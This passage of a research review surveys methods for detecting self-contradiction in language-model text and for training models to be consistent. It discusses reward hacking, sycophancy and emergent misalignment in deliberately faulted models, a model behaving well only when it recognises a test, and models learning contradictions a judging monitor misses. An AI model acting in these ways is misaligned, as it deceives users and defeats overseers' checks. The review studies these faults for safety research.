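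The explanatory sentences raised the share of contradictions retrieved from 74% to 98%. The surrounding clauses cut the final check's false alarms from 29 to 5, because a policy often states a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. CLASH beat both an entailment classifier and a prompt containing the whole document by at least 23 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of contradictions found with the share of alarms that are real.

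Sami and colleagues had themselves written the contradictions in the two policy collections. When they ran the system on unaltered documents, it also found three real contradictions in a university's regulations and two in the personnel policies of a US federal agency. Nobody knows how many others it missed in those documents. The system cannot detect three clauses that are jointly contradictory but consistent in pairs, and it misses any contradictory pair that the retrieval step drops.

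### One score for a whole set

Song and colleagues' Set-Consistency Energy Network (SC-Energy) reads all the statements at once instead of comparing them in pairs. It outputs a single number, the energy E, which should be low for a consistent set and high for an inconsistent one. The network is based on RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. It classifies a set as consistent if E is below a threshold that the researchers chose using separate data.

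Training compares a consistent set C with an inconsistent set I and computes the margin loss

max(0, E(C) − E(I) + α),

where α is the required gap. The loss is zero once the inconsistent set scores at least α higher. If α is 1 and the energies are 0.2 and 0.7, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two scores further apart. An ordinary classifier learns to label one set at a time, whereas this network learns which of two sets is worse.

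Song and colleagues also merge sets and train on eight kinds of comparison. Six compare a consistent set with an inconsistent one. The other two rank inconsistent sets, so that two contradictions score higher than one, and a contradiction mixed with consistent statements scores lower than a contradiction alone. The last ranking doesn't fit well with the requirement that a model never contradict itself. Adding compatible statements to a contradictory set leaves it just as impossible, so the score should never fall as a text grows. In their tests, SC-Energy missed at most 0.5% of inconsistent sets tested alone, but 6% to 7% of those merged with three consistent sets. The extra statements may simply make a contradiction harder to find, since GPT-4o's misses also rose on one of the two datasets.

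That dataset, Set-LConVQA, consists of questions and answers about pictures, without the pictures. Every inconsistent set in it contains at least one contradictory pair, such as statements that a desk is brown and that it is pink. The other dataset, Set-SNLI, combines ordinary sentences by logical rules, and some of its contradictions appear only when all the sentences in a set are considered together. An example is "Either the train arrives at 8 AM or it arrives at 9 AM", together with denials of both times. The sets have three or four statements on average before merging.

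Some of the labels in Set-SNLI look wrong. One of its 51 rules combines a sentence with the denial of something it entails and labels the result consistent. Under this rule, "A couple walk hand in hand down a street" and "No couple is walking together" would be labeled consistent, although another rule labels this kind of pair inconsistent.

The scores below average the F1 for "consistent" and the F1 for "inconsistent". Calling every set inconsistent would score 0.416.

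| Judge | Set-LConVQA, pairs | Set-LConVQA, whole set | Set-SNLI, pairs | Set-SNLI, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.919 |
| Energy network trained on both datasets | 0.440 | 0.969 | 0.534 | 0.941 |

Every judge did better when given the whole set. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data and also given the whole set scored 0.913 and 0.967, so the energy score itself contributed little to the improvement.

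The graded score helps more with locating the faulty statement. Software can remove one statement at a time to find which removal lowers the energy most. In one test, SC-Energy identified every faulty statement and no others 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary classifier, 73% for GPT-4o and 71% for o3-mini. The test used groups of statements in which only one removal restores consistency. In the circle of height claims, removing any of the three restores it, so no judge could tell from the claims alone which one is false.

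### Narrowing down a contradiction

Reading everything at once gets harder as the text grows, because some contradictions depend on every sentence. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a mathematical example that can be restated with people in red or blue shirts standing in a circle. For each pair of neighbours, one claim says whether their shirts are the same colour or different colours. The claims can all be true exactly when the number of "different" claims is even. Changing any one claim changes whether they can all be true, so a judge that overlooks a single claim can only guess.

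Their system, QXR, questions a large language model about selected parts of the text. Suppose the text has four claims:

1. Ada is taller than Ben.
2. Dee is a dentist.
3. Ben is taller than Cal.
4. Cal is taller than Ada.

The model finds the whole set inconsistent, so QXR splits it into claims 1 and 2 and claims 3 and 4. Each half is consistent, so the contradiction must involve claims from both halves. QXR keeps claims 3 and 4 fixed, searches the first half, and finds that adding claim 1 alone causes the contradiction. It then keeps claim 1 fixed, searches the second half, and finds that the contradiction requires both claims. The result is claims 1, 3 and 4.

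With a perfect judge, finding k clashing claims among n takes a number of questions proportional to k log n. For three claims among 100, that is on the order of 20 questions, far fewer than the number of pairs or triples. QXR then deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from each contradiction it has found, and repeats until the judge accepts the remaining claims. According to He and colleagues, this kept substantially more valid claims than having the model judge everything in one step.

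Real judges make mistakes, though. If each of 20 answers independently has a 95% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. QXR also stops as soon as the judge accepts the remaining claims, so a contradiction that the judge cannot detect stays in the text.

### Fitting local judgements together

Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, propose having a language model judge small groups of claims and using mathematics to combine the results. To test the first part, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, with 100 ratings per pair. One test used three claims:

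- The earth is flat.
- The earth has a blue sky.
- Flat planets have red skies.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot, given the background fact that the sky is not both blue and red. Some of the models' ratings were lower for the pair "Flat planets have red skies" and "The earth is flat". One GPT-4 response rated the pair 5, with the explanation that together the sentences might imply a red sky over the earth. Huntsman and colleagues conclude that the hidden inconsistency can be detected and traced to this pair.

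But this pair is consistent, and the models rated it without seeing the claim about the blue sky. They would have had no reason to change the rating if that claim had been "The earth has a red sky", which would make all three compatible. The low rating is therefore not evidence of a contradiction. The useful part of GPT-4's response is the implication about the sky's colour, which software could compare with the other claims.

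The combining step uses *sheaves*, mathematical structures that describe when local pieces of information fit together into a whole. Huntsman and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object. Each corner could belong to a real object, but the three corners cannot be joined as drawn.

We can describe what each group of claims about the earth implies about the world. The claims that the earth is flat and that flat planets have red skies imply that the earth's sky is red. The remaining claim implies that it is blue, so no single description of the world fits both groups. This works only if the descriptions include the sky's colour. If the software recorded only that each claim in a compatible pair can be true, all the pairs would agree, and the software would wrongly accept the whole set.

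Sheaf methods can also measure how strongly the pieces disagree, which may make them more tolerant of noise in a model's ratings. Enough groups must overlap to allow useful comparisons, but the calculation becomes infeasible if too many do. Combining the judgements can also be as hard as propositional satisfiability, which Huntsman and colleagues use as their model of the problem. They outline this step but do not test it on real texts.

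### Large models as judges

*LogiConBench* offers a more detailed test of large models. Its software starts from a simple proposition p and builds a graph of related ones, such as "not p", "p and q" and "p or q". Each link means that one proposition entails or contradicts another. The software picks two to five propositions, finds a path of links that connects them, and lists every way of marking them true or false that is consistent with the links on the path. It then uses templates to turn the formulas into English.

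There are three tasks. In the first, a model sees statements marked true or false and decides whether the marks lead to a contradiction. In the second, it lists all the consistent ways of marking the statements. In the third, it writes new statements that have to fit given facts. These are GPT-5's scores, with worked examples in the prompt for the first two tasks:

| Task | Two statements | Three | Four | Five |
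|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a contradiction | 93.2% | 92.4% | 93.0% | 89.7% |
| List all consistent markings | 41.3% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Write compatible statements | 82.6% | 68.6% | 43.6% | 38.1% |

The leading models mostly scored between 85% and 95% on the first task. On the second, the best model, GPT-5, averaged only 34%. On the third, the best score for five statements was 42.7%, by Grok 4 Fast. Each statement concerns a separate group of facts, and one wrong statement makes the whole combination wrong, so 42.7% corresponds to about 84% of individual statements being right if the groups are equally difficult.

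Errors in the labels may also lower the scores. The labelling method checks only the links on the path, and each link covers only two propositions. Suppose the path runs from "p and q" to p, and from p to "p and not q". Marking all three true respects both links, since each longer statement entails p, but the two longer statements contradict each other, which the method misses. The benchmark's worked example mislabels two of eight possible markings. The second task is especially sensitive to such errors, because a single wrong label makes a correct list count as a failure. The published accuracies for a harder version of the first task are unusable because some exceed 100%.

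Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. With five statements, GPT-5 caught 99.8% of the contradictions but wrongly flagged 20.4% of the consistent sets. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 96.7% of the consistent sets but missed 96.3% of the contradictions, so it would be almost useless as a monitor. GPT-5 would raise many false alarms in practice. If one set in 100 were contradictory, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

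False alarms still accumulate when a model reads the whole text at once. In Song and colleagues' tests on Set-SNLI, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 26% of single consistent sets and 71% of sets made by merging four of these. If it had judged the four parts separately, with independent errors, it would have flagged at least one 70% of the time. SC-Energy's false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 4.3%. The merged sets contain only about 14 sentences each.

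Some mistakes come from confusing contradiction with falsehood. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a rating of 0 to the pair of claims that the earth is flat and that the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated. Its explanation was that science supports one and rejects the other, but both could be true at once. A judge can also miss a contradiction when a claim appears in a different form. Gu and Chen found in 2026 that GPT-5.4-mini still had trouble with contrapositives.

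### What a measured miss rate supports

If a judge catches all of N contradictory texts, the 3/N limit for clean samples also applies to its miss rate. Song and colleagues' test data has 200 inconsistent sets per dataset before merging, so even a perfect score on one dataset would support only a miss rate below about 1.5%.

Suppose a model contradicts itself in 1% of its transcripts, and a monitor blocks everything that the judge flags. If the judge misses 5% of contradictions, about one transcript in 2,000 will contain a contradiction and get past the monitor. Reducing this to one in a million would require a miss rate of one in 10,000. To establish that rate, we would have to test the judge on about 30,000 texts that we know to be contradictory, and it would have to catch every one.

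The result also applies only to texts like those in the test. When Song and colleagues trained SC-Energy on Set-LConVQA alone, it scored 0.987 on that dataset but 0.432 on Set-SNLI, barely better than calling every set inconsistent. Fine-tuning on 200 Set-SNLI examples raised its score there to 0.727.

They also tested SC-Energy on real answers from GPT-4o. The questions came in related groups, such as whether CO₂ increases the polar bear population and whether CO₂ decreases it. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in 48.9% of the groups. SC-Energy missed 45% of these and wrongly flagged 18% of the consistent groups. GPT-4o did worse as a judge of its own answers, missing 61% of the inconsistent groups.

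The miss rate can change even more if a developer trains the model to satisfy the judge. Suppose that 95% of a model's contradictions are obvious and 5% are subtle, and that the judge misses 1% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones, for an overall miss rate of about 5%. If training removes the obvious contradictions and leaves the subtle ones, the model contradicts itself much less often, but the judge misses 80% of the remaining contradictions. Training could also produce new kinds of contradiction that the judge never catches. The developer could then learn little from the judge's approval about how many contradictions are left, and would need to measure the miss rate again on the trained model's texts, using people or a solver to find the contradictions.

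## Training a model to agree with itself

*Consistency training* rewards a model for giving compatible answers to related inputs. This changes the model, whereas solvers and judges check text it has already written. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward compatible answers, because it scores one answer at a time.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply pairs of an input x and a desired answer y, and training maximises the sum of log P(y | x) over all pairs. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each answer the model samples. Both methods optimise a sum of terms that each depend on a single answer.

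Suppose Ada is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal. Two models each get one of the three comparisons wrong, with the same confidence. One reverses Ada and Ben, so its answers still form a consistent order. The other reverses Ada and Cal, so its answers form a cycle and cannot all be true. Both get the same score, so training doesn't favour the consistent model. Removing every error would also remove the contradictions, because true statements never contradict each other, but in practice some errors remain after training.

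Rewards can train a model to contradict itself. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a model rewarded on those ratings scores highest by agreeing with each user, even when two users disagree with each other.

### Scoring several answers together

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a function φ that scores several inputs and answers together. In its simplest form, φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) is 0 if the answers are compatible and −1 if they are not. The model answers each input separately, and the average score E[φ] is the negative of the probability that its answers conflict.

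Developers could use φ as a hard constraint or as a penalty. With L as the ordinary training objective, these are

maximise L subject to E[φ] = 0, and

maximise L + λ · E[φ],

where λ sets how much consistency counts against everything else.

In the main example, one user suggests that the flavour enhancer MSG is harmful, and another suggests that it is safe. A model trained on one answer at a time agrees with both, telling the first user not to eat too much MSG and the second that MSG is totally safe. The consistent model tells the first user that research shows MSG is safe. It agrees with the second, but adds that eating too much is still not good.

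To illustrate the penalty's effect, suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the user and 0.8 if it corrects them.

| Answer to the first user | Answer to the second user | Ordinary reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 2.0 | 2.0 − λ |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Safe | Harmful | 1.6 | 1.6 − λ |

Once λ exceeds 0.2, the consistent pairs of answers score best. But answering "safe" twice scores the same as answering "harmful" twice, so the model has to learn that MSG is safe from some other part of the training.

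Ignoring the user's suggestion is not enough either. Let a and b be the probabilities that the model answers "safe" to the first and second user. Its answers conflict with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

If a and b are both 0.5, the suggestion has no effect on the answer, but the model still contradicts itself half the time. The probability of a contradiction is zero only if a and b are both 0 or both 1. To be consistent across conversations, the model must therefore give the same answer every time.

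For factual questions, Pres and colleagues suggest a φ that requires the model to judge one of two contradictory statements true and the other false. This rule is too strict, because "Ada is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Ada" are both false if the two are equally tall. It also compares only pairs, so it misses cycles of three or more claims. The general framework allows a better choice, such as a φ that checks a whole set of ordering claims for cycles.

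The inputs can also include questions about the model itself. If a model says it would refuse a certain request, φ can check whether it does.

### Objections to the framework

*Position* reports no experiments, but it answers several objections. One is that the framework only moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to define φ and collect related inputs. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising a conflict between two answers is easier than specifying the right answers, and that language models can do much of this work. Their reply is reasonable for pairs like the two answers about MSG, but less convincing for longer texts, where judges raise many false alarms and a model trained against a judge may learn to produce contradictions that the judge misses.

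A model could also satisfy φ by becoming so cautious that it says almost nothing. Pres and colleagues would therefore combine φ with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. They concede that consistency may make the model somewhat less capable where answers ought to depend on context, and leave open how much less. They think a loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if the model became more predictable and easier to audit.

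Another worry is that larger, more general models may outperform models trained for consistency, as they have often outperformed models with useful structure built in by hand. Pres and colleagues answer that φ constrains the model's behaviour but not its architecture.

Two of the objections concern safety. If φ relies on human ratings, training inherits their weaknesses, and people are easily persuaded by plausible explanations. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend using such ratings sparingly. The deeper concern is that strong pressure for consistency might lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues want developers to test for this, but they expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, since a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report a deceptive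 intention. That reply assumes the training has worked on the behaviour a deceptive model would hide.

### Fine-tuning on answers the model approves

One of the earlier methods that fit this framework compares a model's answers with its own judgments of them. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) call the model a generator when it answers and a validator when it judges an answer. A model could agree with itself perfectly by approving everything, so they sometimes asked the generator for a wrong answer, which the validator had to reject. In other tasks, the validator chose between two texts in random order. GPT-4 was consistent only 76% of the time.

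To train a model, they had it answer many questions and judge its answers, kept only the pairs in which the two roles agreed, and fine-tuned the model on those pairs. They then repeated the process with the new model. This needs no correct answers from people. They tested it on Alpaca-30B, an open model, with six tasks that included arithmetic, trivia and harmless replies to harmful questions. These are the averages over the six tasks:

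| | Consistency | Generator quality | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned on all pairs, without the filter | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| First round | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Second round | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Third round | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

The abstract gives average gains of 16% for the generator and 6.3% for the validator. The main text gives 14% and 8.5%, which are closer to the results for the individual tasks.

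The filter improves accuracy because an answer is more likely to be right when both roles agree on it. In arithmetic, filtering raised the share of the generator's answers that were right from 66% to 83%. Consistency also rose from 66% to 87% on writing styles that were not in the training data.

In the third round, however, consistency rose by another point while generator quality fell by more than three points, mainly because of one arithmetic task.

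### Training on logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, train directly on rules such as "if something is a flower, it is mortal". Let p₁ be the probability that the model answers yes when asked whether a daffodil is a flower, and p₂ the probability that it answers yes when asked whether a daffodil is mortal. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, which has the same form as in MODELLOG's tests:

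−log(1 − p₁(1 − p₂)).

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.6, the rule holds with probability 0.64 and the loss is about 0.45.

Training could reduce this loss by raising p₂, but also by lowering p₁ until the model denies that daffodils are flowers. Calanzone and colleagues therefore add the known facts to the rule. If we know that a daffodil is a flower, both answers must be yes, and the loss becomes −log(p₁p₂). Training can lower this loss only by raising p₁ or p₂.

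Because the formula treats the two answers as independent, the loss favours certainty even where the evidence doesn't justify it. A model that gives both statements a probability of 0.7 is coherent, but without the added fact it still has a loss of 0.24. Raising both probabilities to 0.99 would reduce the loss to 0.01.

Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities and tested it on 85 others. Their consistency score is the share of if-then rules that the model's answers satisfy, counting only rules whose "if" part the model labels as true.

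| Method | Consistency on the new entities |
|---|---|
| Macaw-Large without further training | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD, which repairs answers with a solver | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the "if" facts | 0.72 |
| Logic-based loss on the same facts | 0.99 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did badly partly because about 90% of the training facts were false, and the model learned to label almost everything false. It caught up with the logic-based loss when it had more varied data. With 5% of all the facts, fine-tuning scored 0.82 and the logic-based loss scored 0.92. With 75%, both scored 0.98.

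The training thus carried over to entities the model had not seen, but these were similar to the training entities, and the rules came from the same list of 2,224 implications. The experiment did not test whether the model would follow a new kind of rule, or stay consistent when writing free-form text.

### A safety case built on coherent probabilities

Coherence plays a larger role in a proposal by LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio leads. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a system whose core, the Predictor, only estimates probabilities. The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of how likely y is to be true given x.

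The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is computed by assigning initial probabilities to many explanations of the world and updating them on a fixed set of data. The training loss is zero only if Q matches this posterior on every question. Since the posterior obeys the laws of probability, a perfect Predictor would be coherent across all questions and safe from Dutch books.

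Coherence also makes deceptive explanations harder to sustain. The system can support a forecast with intermediate statements, and the Predictor gives each of them a probability. Suppose it gives a 90% probability that a chemical is toxic, and a 90% probability that releasing the chemical will injure someone if it is toxic. It cannot coherently give injury from a release a probability of 10%, because the first two numbers imply at least 81%. The training loss penalises this mismatch, so the Predictor loses accuracy when it gives a plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion.

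Much of the safety case depends on other parts of the design.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| All answers have a single honest target | Coherence of the posterior |
| Misleading explanations are costly | Coherence between the steps and the conclusion |
| The Predictor estimates what is true, not what people say | Data that separate "someone claimed X" from "X", with some help from coherence |
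| The Predictor has no stake in what happens | Training that never rewards the effects of its predictions |
| The system withholds dangerous predictions | A guardrail that uses the Predictor's own risk estimates |
| Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor | Assumptions about how rare such Predictors are |

The main theorem belongs to the last row. It states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R.

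To define R, Bengio and colleagues group the possible Predictors by their training loss before training starts. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C limits how much training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem's strength depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

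A chatbot that could harm its users' mental health illustrates how rare dangerous Predictors are. To harm 100 users, its guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The theorem itself does not assume independence.

A coherent Predictor's mistakes, though, would probably be far from independent. If it underestimated how much isolation harms people, it would underestimate the danger of every message that encourages isolation, so one false belief could cause thousands of errors. The masked generator has the same problem when an early false claim about height forces later ones. Bengio and colleagues would reply that such a Predictor differs from the posterior and so has a higher loss. But the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates,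 so it offers no protection if the posterior contains the same mistake.

The proposal is also still a design. The paper sets out requirements for the data but doesn't give a finished method for preparing it. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a real Predictor will never be perfectly coherent.

### Making a fault more stable

At the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models with one of four faults:

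- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that handles only the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many topics after training on a narrow one, such as risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on an irrelevant clue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6.

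They then applied seven methods of consistency training. In five of them, the model produces its own training answers:

- Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse-Decoding generates answers with different decoding rules, and a second model picks one.
- Multi-View Consistency keeps an answer if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
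- Self-Refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-Rewarding has the model score its own answer and then trains it on the answer and the score.

The other two methods, BCT and ACT, use pairs of prompts, one neutral and one with a cue that tends to trigger the fault. BCT trains the model to give the same answer to both, and ACT trains it to produce the same internal activations on both.

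| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased, all methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

ACT and BCT account for much of the success against reward hacking. If the 63% includes their runs, as seems likely from the run counts, the other five methods together reduced reward hacking in only about 53% of runs. Diverse-Decoding and Self-Refinement did better, reducing it in at least 74% of runs. Every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Self-Confidence reduced sycophancy in only 15% of runs.

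These results seem to conflict with the MSG example, where consistency was supposed to cure sycophancy. The outcome depends on which answers the training compares. A model that always agrees with the user answers the same prompt consistently, so comparing repeated samples does not expose the fault. Comparing its answers to prompts with opposite suggestions would expose it, but none of the seven methods does this. BCT comes closest, and it failed here because the models' answers to the neutral prompts were often already faulty. In earlier work, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy in normal models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly good.

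Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces stable faults and weakens unstable ones. They found that the KL divergence between the training answers of a small and a large model was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and approval, while the reward hacks varied widely.

The analysis also covers methods that pick the highest-scoring of several answers. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are faulty and the method picks from three. If faulty answers always score higher than good ones, the chosen answer is faulty with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they always score lower, the probability is 0.4³, or 6%. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the probability stays at 40%. In most of the experiments the scores were only weakly related to the fault, so picking by score should have had little effect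 on how often the chosen answer was faulty.

In another comparison, Africa and Mani trained models on a single greedy answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection, and reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs. Much of the improvement in reward hacking may therefore come from further training on the model's own text rather than from consistency. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in this comparison, whereas Self-Refinement raised it by 7.8, so selecting or revising answers seems to contribute to the increase in sycophancy.

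The risk to deployed models may be smaller. Among the Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in those without instruction training and fell by 0.2 points in those with it. The faults were also artificial, and the largest models had only one run per setting. But the training had the side effect of making models more compliant with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, which tests for such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Developers who train for consistency would need to repeat their safety tests afterwards.

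### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Many AI systems have a model check its own work. This check would be useless if the model always agreed with itself, because the model would never find an error in its answers.

The arithmetic results from generator–validator training show how this can happen. After the third round, the model's two roles agreed in 96.5% of cases, but only 72.7% of the generator's answers were right. Half of the consistency test asked for deliberately wrong answers, so the validator rejected at most 7% of the answers that were meant to be right. If both figures describe similar questions, the generator gave a wrong answer and the validator approved it at least 20% of the time. Before training, the roles disagreed in 37% of cases, so disagreement was a much more common warning of a wrong answer, though often a false one.

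In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) looked for a link between self-agreement and mistakes in ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, and then answered it. The tests covered 491 concepts. For the medical concepts, they compared each model's self-agreement scores with how often it repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

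The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on a medical exam. In the fitted formula, a 0.3 higher consistency score multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.4, which would raise a 40% chance to 48%.

This does not show that agreeing with itself causes a model to miss its mistakes. The comparison covers only ten models, which differ in many other ways. Within a single model, the model did not repeat significantly more mistakes on the concepts it applied more consistently (p = 0.66). Some models may also be more inclined to say yes, which would raise their scores on tests where they have to approve their own output.

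The most relevant test asked models to write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then evaluate it. The link was considerably weaker without this test. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare the test with a common mistake in deciding how urgently a patient needs care, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a warning sign. A model that accepts incomplete reasoning might overlook such an omission when it reviews its advice, but the study did not examine this.

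### Lower rates without a guarantee

A penalty on conflicting answers makes contradictions less likely, but under softmax sampling E[φ] can approach zero but never reach it. Pres and colleagues note that ordinary gradient training generally cannot enforce a hard constraint. They recommend enforcing such a constraint during generation, by constrained decoding or by discarding answers that violate φ.

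Rare contradictions are also hard to train away. Suppose each training step samples 1,000 groups of answers, and one group in a million contains a contradiction. Then only about one step in 1,000 will contain a contradiction, and the other steps give no direct information about how to avoid it. Training can cover only a small share of the possible groups, since 1,000 people form about 166 million triples, before counting longer cycles. A model may well generalise from the triples it has seen to the rest, as Calanzone and colleagues' model did to new entities, but tests could only bound the rate of remaining contradictions.

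Training reduces the computation needed to enforce a guarantee. If training cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1% for the generator that compares 20 people, the generator would need about 1.2 attempts on average to produce a transcript without a cycle, instead of between five and six.
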